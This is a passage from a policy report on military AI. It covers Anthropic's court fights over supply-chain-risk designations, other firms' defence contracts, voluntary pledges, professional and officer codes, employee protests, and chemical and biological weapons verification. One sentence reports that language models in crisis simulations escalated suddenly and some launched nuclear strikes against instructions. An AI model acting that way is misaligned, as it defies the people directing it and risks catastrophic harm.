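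The government appealed the March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the court in Washington ruled on the other designation. After that ruling, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) reported no further action in California since Lin made her injunction permanent.

### The second case, which Anthropic lost

The other designation is based on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), and challenges to it go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April, that court refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the judges gave more weight to the danger of a court managing the Department's AI supply during a war than to the "relatively contained risk of financial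 harm to a single private company". On 25 September, they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a supply-chain risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| By doing what | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or "otherwise manipulating" a product |
| Did Anthropic qualify? | No | Yes |
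| Did the government punish its speech? | Yes | No, it reacted to the failed contract talks |
| Did Anthropic get due process? | No | Yes, given the urgency |
| Status in late November 2026 | Designation blocked | Designation in force, rehearing requested |

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains the majority's reasoning. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. He read the law as covering what a supplier does to its product, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts because it appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". Otherwise, she warned, the government could label any contractor a risk for enforcing lawful restrictions in good faith.

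Her reading seems the better one, partly because the majority's reading excludes so little. National Law Review notes that an online software provider that can cut off customers who don't pay could also count as a risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) raises the same possibility for a logistics firm that won't send its staff into a war zone without enough protection. Both articles are written for contractors, who have reason to look for such risks, but the examples follow from the ruling.

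The majority also relied on evidence that looks weak in light of the California record. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority cited past refusals that Anthropic had already fixed and the possibility that the company would push updates. By then, the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, and the Department tests each new version before using it. Those tests could miss a hidden flaw, but they could also miss one in any other company's model.

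The Washington ruling currently matters more for conditions of use than Lin's does, because it lets the government exclude a supplier for the restrictions themselves, without having to show bad intent. Federal contractors whose contracts include the FASCSA clause may have to stop using Claude in that work. Anthropic can probably afford this. It had told the California court that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, but the appeals judges noted that its valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. A small firm that depends on defence contracts would have much more reason to give in.

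On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues that the majority turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that reaches every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions, according to Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

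### The terms other companies accepted

While the courts were considering the case, Trump issued NSPM-11, a June 2026 memorandum that covers all suppliers. The White House says it requires agencies to ensure that no company or other entity can, without prior approval, "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system that American forces depend on. The rule is sensible for equipment used in war, because a remote shutdown could kill the people using it. It would also make it harder for a supplier to enforce its conditions by cutting off access after a breach.

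The rule is narrower than the Department's demand to Anthropic. It covers interference with a working system and doesn't, on its face, prohibit a contract from banning particular uses. Claude Gov already met it, since Anthropic could not alter or switch off a delivered model. A supplier may now need permission to repair a dangerous fault, so approval would need to be fast.

In May 2026 the Department announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks. If officials followed Hegseth's January order, all these contracts allow any lawful use. In February, Hegseth told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

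OpenAI made its own deal within hours of the government's action against Anthropic. It published the central clause, which allows use for all lawful purposes. Under the clause, the system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. Days later OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. It also said it would keep its own safeguards running and have security-cleared staff involved.

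These terms are close to what Anthropic wanted on surveillance, although the word "intentional" could exempt data that an agency collects by accident. The weapons clause is much weaker, because it applies only where another rule already requires human control, and Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to control each attack. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". Anthropic had just lost the business to OpenAI, but without the logs, outsiders can't tell whether he was right.

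The Department doesn't seem to have struggled to replace Anthropic. In June, according to MeriTalk, Michael said that the transition was about two-thirds complete and that OpenAI's and Google's models were taking over on classified networks with minimal disruption. But officials still wanted Mythos. April news reports cited by Lin said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. A supplier's refusal matters more if no competitor sells anything as good, and in AI that lead may last only a few months.

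Most companies may not want to refuse military work. In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed decision-makers at AI firms and then interviewed some of them. The firms generally saw the Department as an attractive customer. Bowne also asked about ethics and lethal uses, but concluded that the Department's contract law and purchasing procedures were among the most significant obstacles. Firms wanted contracts that were quick, flexible and negotiable. People who agree to discuss defence contracts may be more willing than others to sell to the military, and the survey predates Anthropic's dispute. Still, the findings suggest that the Department can find more suppliers by simplifying its contracting than by accepting suppliers' ethical limits.

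### How long company pledges last

A company can rewrite a public pledge on its own, whereas it needs the other party's agreement to change a contract. Two of the best-known pledges on military AI ended when the companies rewrote them.

Google pledged in June 2018 not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. It let the Maven contract lapse, but said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. On 4 February 2025 it deleted its list of forbidden uses. Google executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments that share their values should work together to support national security.

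On 10 January 2024, OpenAI removed the ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept a ban on using its service to develop or use weapons. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones. In June 2025 it won a US Department of Defense contract worth up to $200 million.

Both pledges had some value while they lasted. Google gave up work on Maven, and the public list gave employees and journalists something to hold the company to. But both companies made their promises before general-purpose AI models became important to armed forces. Lamberth and Scharre found that states mostly give up weapons with little military value. Companies may behave similarly, keeping a ban on a customer only until that customer has a large budget for their product.

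### Commitments to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies also made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more companies joined later. These included testing models before release, labeling AI-generated content and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The commitments did not limit military use, but they are useful evidence because researchers have checked how far companies kept them.

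*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 scored zero.

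These scores measure disclosure, so they probably understate what companies do. A company might guard its weights well but not say how, because the details would help thieves. Agencies' AI inventories have the same problem. A score of about half is not terrible for a promise with no penalty, but a government that depends on such a promise can't tell from public information which parts the company is keeping.

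On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord under which, according to the Associated Press, companies are to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. He said he would appoint someone to oversee it.

The external auditor is an improvement on 2023, when companies did not have to let anyone check whether they kept their pledges. How much it helps will depend largely on who chooses the auditors and whether they can publish what they find. But even a good auditor would see the model before delivery, not what soldiers or intelligence analysts later ask it to do. Anthropic signed the accord four days after losing in Washington. According to MeriTalk, the armed forces and their contractors had to remove its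 software from their networks by the day it signed.

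## Codes for scientists, engineers and officers

The engineers who build an AI model know more than an outside auditor about what the customer asked for, and the officers who use it know what recommendations it produces in routine use. Professional codes set out when engineers and officers should refuse work or report it. A code has force if someone controls entry to the profession, a body hears complaints, and expelled members lose their livelihood.

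### Losing a licence and losing a membership

Medicine meets all three conditions. British doctors must register with the General Medical Council before they treat patients, anyone can complain about them, and a tribunal can strike them off the register. Engineering meets the conditions for some work. In the United States, only a licensed engineer may sign the plans for a public bridge, and a state board can take the licence away. But most states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers, so many people who design weapons have never needed a licence.

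AI engineers don't need a licence. The closest they have to professional regulators are the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE, the main international body for electrical engineers. Under the ACM's code, members should avoid harm, report risks, and consider "blowing the whistle" if managers do nothing. The IEEE's code puts public safety, health and welfare first, and every member accepts it on joining, according to the IEEE Signal Processing Society. Neither code prohibits work on weapons.

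| | Doctor | Licensed engineer | AI engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls entry? | A regulator | A state board, for some work | No one |
| Who hears complaints? | The regulator | The board | The ACM or IEEE, mostly about their own members |
| What does expulsion cost? | The right to practise | The right to sign plans | Membership, awards and offices |

Both the ACM and the IEEE hear complaints. The ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics decides those it receives. Penalties may include bans from conferences, awards and leadership posts, some of them for life, according to ACM SIGCHI, the association's group on human-computer interaction. The IEEE's heaviest sanction is loss of membership, according to its *Member Conduct Committee*. IEEE Spectrum's *Notice to Membership* (2023) announced a five-year suspension for a senior member who had broken the clause on harassment. The notice listed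 him as currently affiliated with a university, so he could evidently work without the IEEE.

*Using the New ACM Code of Ethics in Decision Making*, by Anderson, Johnson and colleagues, explains that professions wanted codes, and review boards that deterred misconduct, to convince the public that they could regulate themselves. In computing, a review board can't take enough away from members to deter misconduct. A more elaborate procedure wouldn't fix this. Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology has investigators, a disciplinary panel and an appeal panel under its *Disciplinary Regulations* (2024), but most engineering employers in Britain don't require membership.

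Communications of the ACM notes that some people want the ACM to disclose more of its findings. This might help a little, since published decisions could show members how a vague duty to avoid harm applies to work such as targeting software.

Licensing every AI engineer looks unrealistic. American licensing boards introduced an exam for software engineers in 2013 but dropped it in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it. A narrower and more plausible rule would require a licensed engineer to sign an autonomous weapon's test report before forces could use the weapon. Refusing has more effect when the law requires a professional to take part. In February 2006, under a judge's conditions, California could carry out an execution by its usual method only if an anaesthetist took part. The two who had agreed to do so withdrew on ethical grounds, and the state called off the execution. California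 has not executed anyone since, though later lawsuits and a governor's moratorium also explain that.

### The Hague and Tianjin guidelines

The professional codes closest to arms control are for chemists and biologists, because they support treaties that ban whole classes of weapons.

Germany proposed the chemists' code, and the members of the chemical weapons treaty endorsed the idea in December 2014. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, then hosted two drafting workshops in 2015, according to its *Hague Ethical Guidelines 2nd Workshop Report*. The workshops led to the OPCW's *Hague Ethical Guidelines*, which has 37 named endorsers, including specialists from the United States, Russia, China and Iran.

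Most of the nine elements, such as sustainability and education, are general. The most concrete one says chemists should protect chemicals and equipment against theft, and report any misuse to the authorities. Supervisors are also responsible for what their staff do with the chemicals and equipment. The guidelines are meant to be used in writing other codes, including enforceable ones, such as a code that an employer includes in a chemist's contract.

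The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) endorsed the Hague guidelines and promised to pass them on to members in 50 countries, according to OPCW's *IUPAC Endorses The Hague Ethical Guidelines*. In 2016, 30 scientists from 18 countries used the guidelines to draft a Global Chemists' Code of Ethics at a workshop that the US State Department paid for. OPCW (2016) quotes Kabrena Rodda calling the code the first international one built on the Hague elements. Rodda had also endorsed the Hague guidelines, so the second code came partly from the same group of people as the first.

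None of this shows that any chemist has refused a job or reported a colleague because of the guidelines. The treaty and its inspectors, rather than the guidelines, achieved the destruction of all declared chemical weapons by 2023, although OPCW's *Hague Ethical Guidelines Brochure* (2025) mentions the two together. That work was already "close to completion" when experts wrote the guidelines, according to their text.

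The biologists' code began as a paper that China and Pakistan submitted to a review conference of the biological weapons treaty in 2016. Scholars at Tianjin University had drafted it. From January 2021 they revised it with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, an American research centre, and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of the world's science academies. The US State Department and the Chinese Foreign Ministry supported the work, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2021). The academies had endorsed the text by July, and China sent it to the UN General Assembly in September.

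The ten principles in the United Nations' *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (2021) cover more of the research process than the Hague guidelines do. Under them, scientists should look for security risks at every stage of a project and weigh the benefits of publishing a result against the harm it could do. Research institutions and funding bodies also have duties, but unlike the Hague guidelines, the principles include no explicit duty to report misuse.

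InterAcademy Partnership's *Biological Weapons Convention Should Endorse Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* called on the treaty's members to adopt the principles, but they did not do so at their 2022 review conference. The best evidence for the guidelines is therefore diplomatic, in that American and Chinese institutions agreed on a text within months, with both governments' support, when relations between the two countries were poor.

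A similar text for AI researchers seems possible, but it would have less existing agreement to build on. A chemist doesn't have to decide whether making nerve gas for the army is acceptable, because a treaty bans it. There is no such ban on military AI, and many AI researchers think that helping their own country's forces is right. They could probably agree on a code for testing and reporting long before they agreed on which weapons to refuse to work on.

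### When an officer should refuse

Officers are much closer to doctors in this respect. The state commissions them, military courts try them, and a conviction can mean prison as well as the end of a career. American military law makes it a crime to disobey a lawful order, but it does not protect soldiers who carry out an order that any person of ordinary sense would know to be illegal. A court-martial applied that principle in 1971, when it convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering at least 22 villagers at My Lai in Vietnam.

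Lawyers call such orders manifestly unlawful. The standard is deliberately high because an army can't function if soldiers dispute every order. American law presumes that a military order is lawful, and a soldier who refuses one takes the risk of being wrong.

The duty to refuse unlawful orders doesn't fit targets that a machine proposes. A proposal is not an order, so in principle an officer can reject it without disobeying anyone. But an officer can rarely tell from the proposal that a strike would be illegal. An order to shoot prisoners is obviously unlawful, whereas Maven labelled the school in Minab a "Revolutionary Guard facility", which made it look like an ordinary military target. Even an officer prepared to refuse an unlawful order would have seen no reason to reject that target.

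The duty to take precautions matters more here, and how much checking is feasible depends on the time available. If software sends an officer 60 targets an hour, she has a minute for each, which is enough to read the entry but not to ask for a new satellite picture. In 2024, unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine +972 that some of them spent about 20 seconds on each person an AI system had marked for attack in Gaza. The Israeli military said its analysts had to examine every target independently.

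A commander who sets such a pace largely determines how much judgment the officers below him can exercise. He gives that order well before the attack, when they still have time to object. The order probably isn't manifestly unlawful, so they would have to object through the chain of command instead of refusing.

An officer also needs something to check the machine's answer against. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, declared a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, treat this as an act of disobedience and ask whether military AI can allow for it. Besides his intuition, Petrov had other information to compare with the warning. He later said that a real attack would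 have involved far more than five missiles, and that ground radar had not confirmed any.

A House bill from July 2026 would give American commanders a similar check. For the bill's first five years, they would have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Missile defence would be exempt. The bill would also require human oversight or approval of lethal attacks, but one of its supporters warned in a statement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office (2026) that approval alone can become a "rubber stamp". Even a second source would have helped at Minab only if it was more recent than Maven's label.

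Senator Adam Schiff's U.S. Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act), would make the highest-ranking officer with command authority over a weapon accountable for each attack, however much AI contributed to it. A general might therefore answer for what a captain approved in seconds, which would give the general a strong reason to allow more time. The bill does less for the captain. It says tests "may" examine whether operators have enough time to judge and can reject a recommendation, but it doesn't require this.

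### Project Maven and later protests

Company engineers have no comparable legal duty to refuse, but they can refuse together. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, and Google gave up the contract.

The protest changed what Google did for several years but did not stop the project. Palantir became a main supplier. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* notes that Maven has reportedly been used for targeting in the Iran war.

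Later protests have achieved less. Google dismissed 28 employees in 2024 after protests against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon serve the Israeli government and military, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026). During Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense in February 2026, more than 100 Google AI employees asked their chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to adopt Anthropic's two limits, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*. The News International's *Google, OpenAI employees call for military AI restrictions* reports that staff at both companies also signed a joint letter accusing the Department of playing the companies off against each other, a strategy they said "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

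OpenAI made its deal anyway, and Google signed a classified agreement in April. Common Dreams' *600+ Workers Protest* reports that more than 600 Google employees asked the chief executive to reject all classified work, because harmful uses could otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". The court record on Claude Gov supports their reasoning, since Anthropic couldn't see how the military used its model.

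Some Google DeepMind employees have resigned. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes lobbying Dean and other senior people against the agreement, while managers insisted that Google would not give in. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had worked on AI for electricity grids, left in October over Google's military contracts.

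DeepMind employees in London are now trying to unionise. In a vote in May, 98 per cent of those already in the Communication Workers Union supported the plan, though this is little evidence of their colleagues' views. On 12 November two unions asked a British government body to order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a report in WIRED. Google says it has acted in good faith throughout. About 1,200 employees are due to vote soon, according to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026).

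The employees want Google to end its work for the American and Israeli militaries, restore its 2018 pledge on weapons and set up an independent ethics body. They also want an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. British doctors and nurses have had a similar right to refuse to take part in abortions since 1967. Such a right protects the person who refuses, but the employer can still give the work to someone else.

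### Protection for those who report

Employees who report a danger risk their jobs even if they never refuse work. In 1972, San Francisco's new rail system, BART, dismissed three engineers who had warned about its automatic train controls. Months later, a fault in the controls sent a train off the end of the track. The IEEE filed a legal brief arguing that an employer may not dismiss engineers for practising ethically. IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Ethics* says the brief led to an out-of-court settlement, so the case set no precedent.

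American law already protects soldiers, civilian officials and many contractors' employees who report wrongdoing through approved channels. Sen. Schiff's bill would explicitly extend these channels to AI, so that anyone who develops, tests or uses it for military or intelligence purposes could report concerns about safety, privacy or civil liberties to oversight officials. According to *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails*, from the senator's office, the protections draw on the national security memorandum on AI, presumably NSM-25, which President Trump had rescinded three days before Schiff introduced the bill.

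The text has several gaps. It lets the Secretary of Defense update protections as he "considers appropriate", although many reports would concern his own department. Anonymity applies only "when appropriate". Confidentiality does not cover "significant misconduct, including violations of law". This exception may be meant to stop people from hiding their own offences, but read literally, it removes confidentiality from the most serious reports. The section also doesn't protect anyone who goes to the press or refuses an assignment.

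### Should AI researchers help lead arms control?

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US government laboratory, want researchers to do more than refuse. They argue that arms control has depended on physical measurements. Inspectors under a 1987 treaty, for example, could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same by the pattern of neutrons its warheads gave off. No comparable measurement can show whether an AI model would escalate a crisis. In simulations, language models have escalated conflicts suddenly, and some have launched nuclear strikes against instructions. Those models are now well out of date, but there is still no accepted test.

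Diplomats can't develop such a test alone, so Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to help define dangerous capabilities and build tools that rival states would trust. They cite the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. They accept that openness could expose a country's weaknesses, and that decades of talks have produced no inspections for biological weapons. They argue that these obstacles make the risks more urgent, which may be true but doesn't make the technical problem easier to solve.

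They don't address the objection that employers replace people who refuse. Project Maven is strong evidence for it, and so is the list of companies that accepted terms comparable to Google's. Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* names OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon. The objection is weaker against the research Fujimoto and Benz propose, because a new way to check an AI system is useful whoever takes over the researcher's old job.

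Replacing people can also take time, because relatively few engineers can train the most advanced models. DeepMind employees have discussed a "research strike" in which they would stop improving Gemini, Google's main model. Such a strike could make Google fall behind in a close race. It would affect the Department of Defense less, because the department could buy from a competitor unless employees at several companies acted together.

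The case for early warning is stronger. In August 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported, partly from leaked Microsoft documents, that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft investigated and cut off some of the unit's services the following month. The Guardian also reported that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon, so even in this case another company might have replaced Microsoft. But without the leak and the employees who spoke to journalists, Microsoft might have kept supplying the service. On a classified network, only people with security clearance could give such a warning, and they would risk prosecution if they took it to a newspaper.

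## Chemical and biological weapons: a ban with inspectors and a ban without

A treaty can give outsiders the right to look for breaches, rather than rely on insiders to report them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, inspectors visit military depots and private factories. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and outsiders learned of its worst known breach mainly from a defector. The treaties ban similar things but differ greatly in oversight, so comparing them is probably the best available test of what inspectors add.

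Both treaties grew out of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but allowed states to keep them. Lamberth and Scharre note that Britain, France and the Soviet Union joined on condition that the ban would lapse if any other country broke it, so it was closer to a promise not to use gas first. In the late 1960s diplomats began to treat the two kinds of weapon separately. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, having decided they were of little use, and by 1971 governments had agreed on a treaty that banned them without inspections. Armies still valued gas, and the process that led to the chemical ban took 25 years, according to Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare*.

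### How the chemical ban works

The treaty defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts, including one not yet invented, and so do the ingredients for making it, unless someone holds them for a permitted purpose and in types and amounts that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research, policing and protection against gas. Chlorine is therefore legal at a waterworks but is a chemical weapon when someone drops a barrel of it from a helicopter.

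Inspectors can't follow every toxic chemical, so they use three lists to set priorities. The first covers sarin, mustard gas and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use, and a country may hold no more than a tonne of these in total. The second covers chemicals that industry uses in smaller amounts, and the third covers those it uses in larger amounts. A toxic chemical on none of the lists is still illegal as a weapon.

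Thiodiglycol, for example, is on the second list. Manufacturers use it in inks and dyes, but one further reaction turns it into mustard gas. A company that makes more than a tonne of it in a year must report the amount to a national authority, which passes the figures to the OPCW, the organisation in The Hague that implements the treaty. Above ten tonnes, the OPCW can inspect the plant at 48 hours' notice. Its inspectors compare the company's records with its equipment and stock, and may take samples to check that nobody has made any chemical on the first list.

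In a normal year the OPCW carries out up to about 240 inspections of industrial sites, with roughly 500 staff and a budget of about €80 million, which its 193 member states fund. According to *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency TASS, members still owed about a quarter of the 2026 budget in late November. The director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, asked every division to pause operational work from 1 December.

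Eight countries declared stocks totalling 72,304 tonnes. Russia, which had about 40,000 tonnes, finished destroying its stock in 2017. The United States, with about 28,000 tonnes, was the last to finish, in July 2023. Both missed the final deadline of 2012. The other members tolerated the delay, presumably because inspectors at the destruction plants could see the stocks shrinking.

A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not. The accused state can't refuse. Inspectors may arrive in the country 12 hours after the state receives notice, but it can keep them outside the site for several days and cover up sensitive equipment. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours.

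In nearly 30 years, no member has requested a challenge inspection. An accuser might have to reveal what its spies know, and would look foolish or malicious if the inspectors found nothing. The accused might also demand an inspection in return. The possibility of a challenge inspection may have deterred some cheating, but nobody can measure that. *Compliance and Enforcement* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2019), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, found that states also make too little use of gentler tools such as formal consultations, which can settle minor technical questions before they become accusations.

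Much of the enforcement happens inside each country. Members must make it a crime for anyone on their territory, and for their own citizens abroad, to do what the treaty forbids to states. Because the treaty defines chemical weapons by purpose, such a law can be very broad. American prosecutors used the US law to charge Carol Anne Bond, who had put toxic chemicals on the door handle and letterbox of a woman who was having a child with Bond's husband. The woman burned her thumb. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not cover such an ordinary crime.

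Members also may not trade certain chemicals with countries outside the treaty, a restriction that Revill and colleagues call a potent economic incentive to comply. If a member seriously breaches the treaty, the yearly conference of all members can suspend that member's rights, recommend joint measures against it, or take the case to the United Nations.

### What happened in Syria

Syria joined the treaty to avoid an American attack. On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. They killed more than 1,400 people, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, though other estimates are lower. The United States threatened air strikes against President Bashar al-Assad's government, then agreed with Russia on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the treaty within weeks. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and ships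 had carried all of them out of the country by June 2014.

The declaration was incomplete. Syria named 26 sites, but the OPCW has reason to believe there were about 100 more, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Syria amended its declaration many times as inspectors found inconsistencies. Its forces also kept using chemical weapons, mostly chlorine, which they could buy legally. In April 2017 they attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin and killed about 90 people.

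At first the OPCW's investigators in Syria could establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who. From 2015 a joint team from the OPCW and the UN could name the attackers, and it blamed the Syrian government for the chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in the Security Council in November 2017. The OPCW's members got around the veto in June 2018 by voting 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify attackers itself.

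Russia argued that this went beyond what the treaty allows. Revill and colleagues warn that improvised procedures are more open to such criticism than ones written down in advance, which is a reason to include attribution procedures in a treaty from the start. The new team still found, in April 2020, reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks with sarin and chlorine in 2017. Syria ignored a deadline to declare the weapons, and in April 2021 members voted 87 to 15 to suspend its voting rights, the first time they had done this to any country.

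The suspension came three years after the last major attack, so it can't have stopped the attacks. It also didn't persuade Assad to reveal his remaining stocks. That changed only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons* reports that Syria's delegate told the Security Council the new government had helped the OPCW visit 23 sites by early 2026. The government has since given the OPCW more than 100,000 pages of documents, Asharq Al-Awsat reports.

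In May 2026 the OPCW announced that dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets had been found in Syria. The Executive Council restored Syria's rights in July, and in August inspectors confirmed the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. They found more suspicious equipment in November. Syria now wants a timetable for finishing the work and ending the special measures against it, according to Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*. So the suspension had some value, because the new government wanted to regain its rights, but the inspectors needed a cooperative government to find weapons that had been in the country for over a decade.

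### Russia's lost seat

Members have treated Russia differently. The British government called Russia the gravest threat to the treaty in its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, from November 2026. It accused Russian agents of using the nerve agent Novichok in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, which led to the death of Dawn Sturgess, and of poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. It also said that Russian troops use riot-control agents against Ukrainian soldiers. The treaty allows police to use these agents on crowds but forbids them as a method of warfare. Russia denies the accusations.

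The OPCW has confirmed a toxic substance in samples from the front in Ukraine's Dnipropetrovsk region, according to UA.News' *Russia lost the election to the OPCW's governing body*, but it hasn't formally said who used it. Ukraine published its own investigation in November. Ukraine and Britain now want the OPCW to identify those responsible, as it did in Syria.

OPCW members have kept Russia off the 41-seat Executive Council by voting for other countries. In 2023 Russia received 65 votes, one too few, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* (2026). It received 51 in 2025 and 46 on 24 November 2026, when Poland received 117 and Estonia 111.

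Britain argued in its *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* (2025) that a state which breaks the treaty should not help decide how others carry it out. Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, complains in TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc* (2026) that countries with the same military and political interests now hold over a third of the seats. He has an obvious motive to complain, but the council needs a two-thirds majority for decisions of substance, so a bloc of that size could stop any of them if it voted together.

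Losing the seat is a mild punishment, because Russia is still a member and still votes in the yearly conference. Members also didn't have to establish a breach before voting for another country, which made the step easier to take but gave it less authority than the decision on Syria. If Britain's account is right, the loss of the seat hasn't changed what Russian troops do in Ukraine.

### The biological ban and the Soviet programme

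Members of the biological treaty promise never to develop, produce or keep germs or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. This again defines the ban by purpose. The treaty also bans equipment for delivering these agents. Members must take any necessary measures to enforce the ban at home, but unlike the chemical treaty, the biological treaty doesn't explicitly require them to pass criminal laws.

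*With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) reports that the Biological Weapons Convention has 189 members and no independent inspection body. The treaty's support unit in Geneva has about four staff. Since 1987, members have exchanged yearly reports on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks. Their commitment to do so is political, not legally binding, and nobody checks the reports. About half of the members submit one, up from about four in ten in the early 2010s.

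A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects a breach can consult the other members or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running a biological weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories and asked the Council to investigate. Only China voted with Russia, and the proposal failed. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged attack, but not to look for a secret stockpile.

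The Soviet Union helped launch the treaty and then broke it on a huge scale. In the early 1970s, around the time the treaty opened for signature, it began expanding its weapons programme and hid much of the work in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

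In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a weapons accident, but some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. No outsider had the right to inspect the site.

The story lost credibility a decade later. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme. Britain and the United States privately pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 their experts visited four sites. Their hosts obstructed them, but they saw aerosol test chambers that were hard to explain as equipment for peaceful research. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that Russia had inherited a weapons programme and ordered an end to it. Researchers who went to Sverdlovsk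 that year found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

In 1992 Russia agreed to further visits, but they stopped within a few years, and foreigners never got into its main military laboratories. The US State Department still judges that Russia has an offensive programme. Russia denies it, and the treaty gives neither country a way to settle the question.

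### The failed protocol and the present talks

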